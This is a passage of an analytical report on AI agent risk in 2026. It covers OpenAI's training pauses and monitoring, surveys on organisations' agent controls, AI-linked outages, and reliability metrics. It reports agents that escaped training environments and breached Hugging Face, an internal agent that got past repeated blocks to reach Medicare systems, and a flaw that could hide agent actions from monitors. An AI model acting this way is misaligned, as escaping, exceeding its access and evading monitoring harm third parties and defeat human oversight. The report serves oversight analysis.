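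The breach was one reason for these measures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also mentions early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking capability.

During the pause, OpenAI moved an undisclosed number of staff to security, safety and alignment work. It also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

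OpenAI then replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the breach. A replay also cannot show whether the person who received the alarm would have acted on it.

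Better evidence comes from the incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

Suppose a similar incident occurs, the alert comes after 15 minutes, and the responder uses the full half hour:

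15 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 46 minutes

That would have been fast enough in July, when agents took more than a day to get from their test environment to Hugging Face. It would be far too slow for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

The September response supports the more favourable view that laboratories do detect and stop misconduct by their agents and publish what they find. OpenAI also searched what it describes as billions of past agent runs for misconduct and found the Medicare breach that way. Services Australia apparently learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by late October. The number of disclosures is a poor way to rank companies, because a laboratory that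 searches less would have fewer incidents to publish.

The harsher reading better fits OpenAI's record up to July, though the kinder one fits September. OpenAI extended monitors it already had only after a breach of someone else's live systems, which counts against it. Few of its customers have comparable security staff or know as much about how the models behave. The improvement within two months is evidence that faster detection is possible, but it comes from a single incident, and OpenAI measured the detection time itself.

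### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would amount to a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument about a system's risks that is used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

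OpenAI's suggested safeguards resemble the controls in the earlier sections. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of agents' actions, live monitoring, and an urgent alert that reaches a person and automatically pauses the run. OpenAI also recommends using frontier models to attack the test environment and find its gaps.

The proposal would require a laboratory to show its evidence before granting more authority, instead of explaining afterwards why the controls failed. But it covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company or by customers. It also does not specify who would reject a weak safety case.

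### From October to December

OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. Before restarting training, it cut its training environments off from the live internet and had teams of its own agents try to escape from them. Some succeeded. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found, and that none gave agents a trivial way to reach the internet while evading its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

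That last assurance deserves some caution. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

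ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI announced longer assessments by four outside organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

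Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

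The restriction matters because an outsider who saw only the monitoring system could not have learned what went wrong in the summer. They would have found that the alarm worked on 27 June. To learn why the run continued, they would have had to talk to the people on call or read their messages to each other.

The same month, California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, and it can't be compared with the 100 organisations OpenAI notified, since one incident may affect several organisations.

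On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

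At the start of December, OpenAI called for shared standards that would require every laboratory to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced. The first requirements would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as capability grows. If so, laboratories may need to do further work to keep detection times at September's levels.

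InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company says it decided this independently of any security incident, so the delay should not be counted as a response to the breaches it disclosed in July.

### Hacking tests and ordinary work

In a hacking test, a model tries to break into a system. Laboratories switch off some safeguards for these tests so that they can measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

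These conditions made a large difference in a test OpenAI built after the breach to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. Both results come from OpenAI itself, but they are good reasons not to use the Hugging Face breach to estimate how often a customer's agent will attack another company.

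Some incidents began with a mistake in setting up a test. On 29 July Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, reported that it had told models they were offline when they could reach the internet. One fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model could therefore do harm while following its instructions, and a company that mislabels a live database as a test copy runs the same risk.

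The Medicare case is harder to dismiss because a business might give an agent the same kind of task, looking up public spending, and this agent went past repeated blocks to complete it. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so a released product might have stopped sooner. But OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing old records, and few businesses would have a reason to search theirs unless something had visibly broken.

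An agent in ordinary operations also rarely needs to break into a system. The owner of prod-api has already given the agent a valid credential, so a monitor designed to detect escapes would classify a harmful restart as normal work. A laboratory's record of catching escapes is therefore a poor guide to how soon the owner would notice the mistake.

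## What organisations report about their own readiness

Few companies have published as much about their agents as OpenAI did after July, so for most organisations the evidence comes from surveys of executives and security staff. The consultancy Deloitte ran one of the largest, which TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* dates to August and September 2025. The 3,235 respondents ranged from directors to top executives and worked directly on their companies' AI projects, according to Deloitte (2026). Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents.

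Most of the other surveys come from companies that sell tools for controlling agents. Okta, which sells identity software that manages who or what can sign in to a system, published *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) and *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). (A CISO is a chief information security officer.) The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, ran two surveys for other sellers of identity software. Aembit paid for the one that Baron (2026) reports in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, and Token Security paid for the one in CSA's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery, published Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026) and supported the study described in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). The software company OpenText sponsored a Ponemon Institute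 survey, which Security Management summarises in *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*.

| Survey | Sponsor | Date | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Deloitte | August–September 2025 | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries |
| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | December 2025–January 2026 | 804 executives at large companies that use agents |
| Baron | Aembit | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals |
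| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals |
| Okta, March | Okta | March 2026 | 292 executives and 492 office workers |
| Ponemon, in Security Management | OpenText | Published March 2026 | 1,878 IT and IT security practitioners |
| Rubrik Zero Labs | Rubrik | Published April 2026 | 1,625 IT and security leaders |
| Okta, June | Okta | June 2026 | 306 security chiefs and other security executives |

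### Results by type of control

The next table sorts the main results, following each publisher's description of the question.

| Control | What respondents rated or reported | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | A mature governance model for agents | 21% | Deloitte |
| Permission | Agents have clear identities and suitably limited access | 17% very confident, 40% moderately | Baron |
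| Permission | Agents often receive more access than they need | 74% agree | Baron |
| Permission | Can centrally control what agents access | 46% | Okta, June |
| Permission | Reviews agents' permissions | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Monitoring | Can identify all agents | 47% | Okta, June |
| Monitoring | Can detect AI acting outside its intended scope | 95% confident | Okta, March |
| Monitoring | Complete oversight of active agents | 23% | Rubrik Zero Labs |
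| Monitoring | Can tell agents' actions from people's | 32% very clearly | Baron |
| Recovery | Could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access | 29% very confident, 35% moderately | Baron |
| Recovery | Can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes | 26% | Okta, June |
| Recovery | Robust, fully tested rollback | 30% | Economist Enterprise |
| Recovery | Can undo specific agent actions without a full reset | None | Rubrik Zero Labs |

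Respondents are fairly confident about stopping an agent, but they rate undoing its actions as the weakest of these abilities. In Baron's sample, 29% were very confident that they could revoke an agent's access rapidly, while only 17% were very confident about its permissions, a difference that is unlikely to be chance even with 228 respondents. Undoing scores low in both surveys that asked about it, and Economist Enterprise reports that 43% of organisations have recovery processes that don't cover all agents or types of incident.

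The ranking is tentative, because Rubrik backed both of the surveys on rollback. In the Economist Enterprise study, about a third of organisations had full visibility into their agents, so monitoring scored barely higher than rollback. "Rapidly" may also mean something slower than an agent requires. Okta reports that 55% of companies can revoke an agent's access within hours, but doesn't make clear whether this includes the 26% that can do so within minutes.

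The most useful answers concern facts that a colleague could check and don't depend on what a respondent means by "mature". Among Baron's respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 43% said their agents act through shared service accounts, 31% under a person's identity and 36% under identities of their own. Nine per cent said they rarely or never replace their agents' credentials, and another 33% didn't know how often they do. In the survey for Token Security, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, a forgotten agent's credential may remain valid for years. These answers are consistent with the excess permissions found in cloud accounts.

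### The missing undo button

Rubrik Zero Labs reports that 88% of respondents want an "undo" button for specific agent actions and that none currently has one. Rubrik's press release (2026) instead reports that 88% say they lack the ability to roll back agent actions without disruption. This is a different finding, because a company can lack a tool without wanting it. The release's wording also allows for up to 12% of companies having the ability, whereas the report found none. SC Media follows the report, writing that nearly nine in ten leaders want the ability. The 88% should therefore be treated as a measure of demand.

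A literal "none" is hard to believe. If just 1% of organisations had such a tool, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 1,625 would be about one in 12 million. Many companies also use coding agents with version control, which lets a developer reverse one of the agent's edits without resetting anything else. The question may have described something much broader, such as a single undo button for every system an agent can reach, or respondents may have had no way to say that they already had the tool. The report's summary makes the weaker claim that "nearly all" leaders lack the capability.

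Economist Enterprise's figure of 30% is well above zero, although Rubrik supported that study too. Its respondents were business executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which can afford better tools. They may also have counted restoring a whole system as rollback, or trusted a procedure that their engineers would not. It is impossible to say how much of the difference is real without the full wording of both questions.

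Rubrik has a direct interest in the survey's result. Its product brief advertises Agent Rewind, which undoes an agent's changes without a full system restore, and this is almost exactly what the survey offered respondents. The shortage is probably real, but Hapuarachchi's review of 38 products and agent systems is better evidence of it than a survey in which nearly all respondents said they would like a way to undo an agent's changes.

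### Is confidence in recovery falling?

Most of these surveys cover a single point in time, so they can't show that controls are falling behind. Rubrik has the most promising series over time. The share of its respondents who expect recovery from a cyber incident to take a day or more was 18% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. With samples of about 1,600, a 20-point rise is too large to be due to chance alone, but Rubrik may not have asked the same question of the same kind of people each year.

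The survey respondents look similar in at least the first two years. Rubrik (2025) describes a September 2025 Wakefield Research survey of 1,625 security decision-makers in ten countries, half of them chief information or security officers. Rubrik (2025) also reports that an earlier survey, probably the source of the 2024 figure, had over 1,600 respondents in ten countries, half of them in those two jobs. Wakefield also supplied the 2026 sample, but the 2026 report doesn't give the respondents' countries or the survey dates.

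The two recovery figures for 2025 cannot be answers to the same question. In the November 2025 press release, 58% of respondents expected to need at least two days to return to full service after a compromise. The 2026 report's chart gives only 30% for 2025 under the label "24 Hours or More", which would include everyone who needs two days. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Identity Crisis*, the full report behind the press release, may explain the mismatch. Its chart shows the time needed to recover *identity infrastructure*, the systems that check who is signing in, while the 2026 chart refers to recovery from an incident in general.

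If the 58% belongs to the identity question, the rest of the series is consistent. In the November release, the share expecting to recover fully within 12 hours fell from 43% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. That leaves a plausible 42% who expected to need between 12 and 24 hours or didn't know. Confidence in recovery therefore probably fell between 2024 and 2025, and perhaps again by 2026.

It is less clear that agents contributed to Rubrik's result. The question covers every kind of cyber incident, including ransomware, and Rubrik presents the result as extending beyond AI. The question also measures how quickly companies expect to recover. A company might believe it can restore its main database in six hours, then find in its first practice that it takes thirty. Its answer to Rubrik would get worse, although it would be better prepared than before. Actual recovery times from practice restores would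 be much better evidence.

Other comparisons over time give mixed results. In the November release, 58% of respondents expected agents to drive at least half of the attacks they would face in the coming year, but in the 2026 report only 47% did. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 37% of organisations had a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than a year earlier. Okta reports significant progress, but it compares the 10% with a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities to the 53% with an established strategy for deploying AI. A company could therefore count towards the increase by planning to buy more agents, even if it had no strategy for managing non-human identities.

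In the Economist Enterprise study, 90% of respondents said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. In Rubrik's survey, 86% expected agents to outpace their company's guardrails within a year. The first result deserves some weight because the admission is embarrassing and executives have no obvious reason to make it falsely. The second is weaker because the question printed in Rubrik Zero Labs' report is *how soon* agents are likely to outpace the guardrails, which assumes that they will.

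### Why self-reported readiness is unreliable

Okta's two surveys are a good test of how far such answers can be trusted, because the same research firm, Apprize360, ran both within about three months. In March, 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, and 95% were confident that it could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. In June, only 47% of security executives were confident that they could identify all their agents. An organisation probably can't reliably detect when agents it doesn't know about act outside their intended scope.

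Nothing that happened in the spring would explain such a drop. The March group included chief executives and heads of engineering, while the June group consisted of people responsible for security. Finding *all* agents is also a stricter standard than having visibility into AI tools. Respondents to both surveys may have answered honestly, but the results give very different impressions of how well companies can monitor agents.

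Rank makes a similar difference in Ponemon's results. Among top executives, 65% said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. Staff are more likely to have used the tools, though some may not know about everything the company has. If executives are generally too optimistic, Deloitte's 21% may be too high.

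Companies may also have interpreted "mature" differently. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on which decisions agents may make alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. A company with two of the three might reasonably answer either way. None of the examples concerns recovery, so a company could meet this standard without ever having tested a backup. The remaining 79% also include companies with few agents to govern. According to TechTarget, only 23% of surveyed companies were using agents at least moderately at the time.

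Okta defines its top maturity level, "Advanced", as having automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring for all identities. Yet only half of the companies that put themselves at this level say they can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, which seems inconsistent with having real-time controls. Okta concludes that more mature companies contain rogue agents faster, but this is partly circular, because its definition of maturity includes fast access control.

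Some reported findings also differ from what the survey asked. Baron found that 68% of organisations could not *very clearly* distinguish agents' actions from people's. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) drops the "very", so organisations that could distinguish them fairly clearly are counted among those that could not. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the person or context behind them. Okta's June report lists the statement "I know what my agents can connect to" but presents agreement with it as the ability to control that access. An engineer can know that an agent has an account-wide key and still be unable to restrict it.

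Some survey findings also rest on small samples or inconsistent answers. Okta's finding that security chiefs in Germany combine the highest confidence with some of the lowest maturity is based on about 26 people. In Baron's survey, 18% of respondents reported no use of agents, but only 15% said that agents were not used in production. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because organisations that don't use agents can't have them in production. If the non-users also answered the questions about controls, they may have lowered the scores by reporting no controls over agents they didn't have.

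### What the sponsors were selling

Aembit and Token Security paid for their surveys and helped write the questionnaires, as Baron and Cloud Security Alliance (2026) disclose. Cloud Security Alliance staff analysed the answers, which is better than a vendor analysing its own data, but the choice of questions still influences which problems a survey can find. Aembit sells identities for agents, and its survey found that agents borrow other identities. Token Security sells software that discovers agents, and 82% of its respondents had discovered unknown agents in the past year.

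Two more CSA surveys follow the same pattern. In a survey sponsored by Strata Identity, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), sponsored by Oasis Security, reported that 78% lacked policies for creating AI identities. All four surveys come from one organisation and have sponsors in the same industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent surveys would be.

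A result can be true even if its sponsor has an interest in it, and companies may well sell these products because customers need them. But the same number can often support the opposite conclusion. The 82% who discovered unknown agents had evidently looked for them, and a company that never looks would report none. Of the same respondents, 68% were highly confident in their visibility. Some were probably overconfident, and others may have been confident because they had just completed a search.

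### Answers that favour the organisations

Several results in these surveys do not fit the sponsors' account well. In the survey for Token Security, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, and only 13% ran fully autonomous agents. Most documented each agent's purpose and reviewed its permissions. When Baron asked which capabilities would most help organisations use more agents safely, only 24% chose an immediate kill switch, while 52% chose real-time visibility. Perhaps organisations already had a way to stop agents, since only 7% reported having no clear way to revoke access, though many had probably never tested it.

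Ponemon's survey contains the clearest evidence of restraint. Only 38% of respondents said their organisation had fully or partly adopted agents, and the most common reason for not adopting them, cited by 43%, was a lack of proper risk and security controls. This counts against the claim, because these organisations are withholding authority until their controls improve. Pan and colleagues heard much the same from teams that kept their agents read-only. Security Management also presents the 43% as the share of organisations that lack the controls to manage agents, which would seem to support the claim if read without the survey's context.

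The US Census Bureau's figures don't cover controls, so the more specific answers in the vendors' surveys are the best self-reported evidence for now. Those answers are mixed. In Baron's survey, 53% of organisations required a person to approve or review agents' high-impact actions, but 39% only logged and monitored such actions afterwards.

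## Whether operational failures have risen with AI use

If controls are really falling behind, live systems should be failing more often. The public evidence consists mostly of incident lists, which count failures but leave out all the actions that went well. A list therefore supplies only the top half of this fraction:

failure rate = failures / actions taken

Weekly use of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. If the risk per user had stayed the same, a complete list of failures would show about five times as many a week by June. A mere doubling would mean that the risk per user had fallen.

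The failure rate for AI also needs to be compared with the rates for people and ordinary scripts, which break live systems too. Fortune (2021) reported that an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable set off a surge of traffic that cut some customers off from its cloud services. If an AI agent did the same today, the failure would appear on lists of AI incidents. But where agents have taken over work from scripts, some of their failures replace ones the scripts would have caused, so they don't add to the total.

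### How a failure gets onto a list

The OECD's incident monitor compiles its entries from news coverage. A failure is included only if someone notices it, makes it public and connects it with AI. Few companies search their old records for unnoticed failures, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach. The details of the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions are public because the owners wrote about them. A company has little reason to announce that its agent wrecked a database table if staff restored it in ten minutes, so the monitor undercounts failures and over-represents disasters.

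Press interest can have the opposite effect, because an outage possibly involving AI may get coverage that an ordinary outage of the same size would not. If reporters become more interested in AI from one year to the next, the list grows even if agents fail no more often.

The entries can also be wrong, as with the data losses listed for those two deletions. The monitor is still useful for learning what kinds of failure can happen, but a rise in its count is weak evidence that failures are becoming more common.

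### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, when customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and reportedly lost 6.3 million in another on 5 March. Some of these orders may only have been postponed, since customers could come back later.

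Amazon's 5 March outage lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

Amazon discussed the outages at its weekly retail operations meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to Futurism, one contributing factor listed in the note was "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

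Amazon published a correction on 11 March, three weeks after a similar post about the Kiro case, as Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* notes. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

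"Unrelated to AI" is too strong, because an engineer who opened the wiki page might have noticed that it was old, while an AI tool's answer can hide the age of its source. But the briefing note isn't conclusive either, because it predates the meeting that was to examine the causes. Someone may have deleted the reference because it was embarrassing, or because the evidence didn't support it.

The number of AI incidents that week therefore depends on the definition. It is zero if only incidents involving AI-written code count, and one if any incident in which an AI tool played a part counts. The first version of the note suggests a longer pattern. The harm is even harder to attribute, because Amazon's correction doesn't identify which outage involved the bad advice. AI played a part in about 2% of the orders reported lost on the two days if it was the 2 March outage, or 98% if it was the one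 on 5 March.

### The 90-day reset

Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them, and had to follow automated reliability checks. Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, called the approach "controlled friction".

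The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this. Its denial is consistent with the reset if the extra reviews applied to all critical changes, not just AI-assisted ones. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the senior-approval rule as fact and recommends a similar one to other companies.

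If the reset began around the time of the meeting, it was due to end in early June. Amazon does not appear to have published the reset's results, so it is unclear whether the company kept the extra reviews or had fewer outages. A fall in outages would have been hard to interpret, because extra reviews probably reduce the number of changes, and the months after a week with four severe incidents would probably have been calmer anyway.

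### One person's change

Amazon's explanation and its remedy both suggest that one person's mistake could get too far without a second check. Such a check matters wherever the mistake comes from:

expected outages = changes × share that are faulty × share of faulty changes that get through

Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a month to a critical system. Normally 1% are faulty, but bad advice from an AI tool raises this to 2%. The table shows the expected number of outages if each uncaught faulty change causes one.

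| Faulty changes that get through | Without the bad advice | With the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 10 |
| One in ten | 1 | 2 |

A better check prevents most of the outages in either column. It would stop a bad change whether the engineer misremembered a setting, relied on an old wiki page or followed advice that an AI tool took from that page. But the bad advice doubles the number of outages, so a company can't dismiss the AI's contribution just because a check was missing.

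AI can also increase the first term, the number of changes, even if each change is as safe as before.

### Twice the changes at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

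The researchers also counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a flat rate at twice the volume still means about twice as many reverts. If 2% of pull requests are reverts, engineers have 20 to deal with at 1,000 pull requests and about 42 at 2,090.

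The actual increase per developer was probably smaller. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests as before adopting AI, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. However, the company as a whole made 3.1 times as many pull requests, partly because it had more active developers, so it probably had well over twice as many reverts in total.

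Revert counts also leave out failures that engineers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other type. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones made with AI, but they found that AI-authored changes were not disproportionately likely to be followed by a bug fix rather than a new feature. Neither reverts nor bug-fix pull requests show how many outages occurred.

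Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The revert rate may have stayed flat because AI review made up for the loss of human review, but some faults may also have gone unnoticed because fewer people were reading the code.

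The company was an unusually favourable setting, with many new code repositories and no spending limits on AI tools. The productivity gains were small and statistically uncertain in its older repositories, so the results may not apply to a bank with decades-old software.

### What the delivery data show

DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, studies many organisations and measures stability with two rates, which the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) explains. The change failure rate is the share of deployments (changes put into live use) that fail. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and caused by production problems. Unlike incident lists, both rates account for the total number of deployments, but DORA's annual figures rely on what respondents report.

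In DORA's 2024 survey, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, according to TechTarget. The 2025 survey used a different scale, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* reports that in the 2025 survey, AI use was associated with faster development but still with lower stability. It adds that the researchers had not shown that AI-generated code directly causes more failures, and that the larger volume of changes also contributes.

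Lower stability can be acceptable if recovery is easy. In a passage about internal software platforms, DORA suggests that performance can rise despite greater instability because a platform makes it "fast and cheap to recover". This tradeoff is reasonable for a web page that engineers can roll back in a minute, but not for a database with untested backups.

DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI coding tools predicts an early dip in productivity and a period of instability. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026) gives three reasons: teams need time to learn, developers have more code to check, and testing and approval become bottlenecks. The DORA report treats the dip as a normal stage of adoption. On that view, controls fall behind at first but can catch up if the organisation invests in them.

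In a personal blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, 7ynk3r (2026) says that the change failure rate in the report's model rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption. If deployments also doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, failures would rise from 50 to 120. But these rates come from a model of costs and benefits, not from measurements at any company.

*Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports a much larger increase. The company's 2026 data show incidents per pull request up 242.7% and bugs per developer up 54%, while merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16.2%. If these figures are right, a company could have many more incidents even if its revert rate stayed flat, as it did at He and colleagues' company.

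7ynk3r attributes a 242% increase in incidents per pull request to DORA, but the number appears to be Faros AI's, so the two sources don't confirm each other. The blog also says that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both figures describe the same teams, their pull requests must have fallen by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the 16.2% rise in pull requests per developer. Averaging across different teams might explain the discrepancy, but until someone explains it, 242.7% is a poor estimate of how much more often AI-assisted changes fail.

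CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) analysed over 28 million workflows, the automated runs that build and test code. According to Thoughtworks, a consultancy, only 70.8% of runs succeeded on main branches, the shared versions of code from which teams usually release software. That was the lowest share in five years. These failures may mean that the code got worse, but they are not outages, and a failed test often stops a faulty change before it reaches customers.

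For the median team, activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, rose by 15%, but activity on the main branch fell by 7%. Thoughtworks regards this as a bottleneck in delivery. It is also some evidence against the claim that operational failures have risen with AI use, because the additional code was not all reaching live systems.

### Two failures in November 2026

Microsoft's workplace services and the US air traffic control network suffered major failures a day apart in November 2026, and some people suspected that AI had caused them. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports preliminary findings that point to other causes.

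Microsoft traced its outage on 12 November to a software defect in its network gateway servers that had gone undetected since July. A routine transfer of Microsoft Teams traffic put more load on the servers while about 14% of their capacity was already unavailable. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and spread the failure, until more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved.

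On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. Its older telecommunications equipment had become unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites under investigation. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the halt. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though investigators were still looking for the root cause.

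These findings could change, and Microsoft has an interest in clearing AI agents of blame because it sells them. Its denial also leaves open whether an AI tool helped write the faulty code. But neither failure should be attributed to AI on suspicion alone, so anyone who added them to an incident list that week should now remove them or mark them as unconfirmed.

AI may still have contributed indirectly, without any agent touching a live system. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, blamed that week's outages on companies patching security flaws "on much larger scale". AI models have recently found thousands of such flaws, which gives administrators more patches to install and less time to test each one.

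His explanation does not clearly fit the two cases. Installing a router is different from patching a security flaw, and one of Microsoft's defects was months old. Deutscher mentions a second Microsoft bug that appeared the day before the outage, but does not say whether it came from a security patch.

### More failures or a higher failure rate

AI has probably increased the number of faulty changes that engineers have to deal with, at least in companies where it has greatly increased the number of changes. It is much less certain that each change has become more likely to fail. Revert data from He and colleagues suggest that it hasn't, while DORA's surveys and Faros AI's incident data suggest that stability has declined. An on-call team that hasn't grown may struggle with more faulty changes even if the failure rate is flat.

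These data also mostly cover writing and releasing code, not agents acting directly on live systems. Code usually passes through tests and a release process before it reaches customers, while an agent with the right credential can restart a service or delete a volume immediately. The owner of prod-api therefore couldn't use a low revert rate for an agent's code to judge how often the agent's restarts go wrong.

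## Metrics for deciding whether a system is ready

The owner of prod-api needs figures for the agent's actions and for the controls around it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability has to define failure, describe the conditions it covers and include evidence from those conditions. The owner can test the claim that "with its current model and permissions, the agent restarts the wrong service less than once in 100 restarts", but not the claim that "the agent is reliable", which meets none of these requirements. The first claim no longer applies if the model or the permissions change.

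### Installed controls and tested controls

Some metrics show only that an organisation has installed a control. Others show how well the control worked when someone tried it.

| Metric | Shows | Formula | Data needed | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
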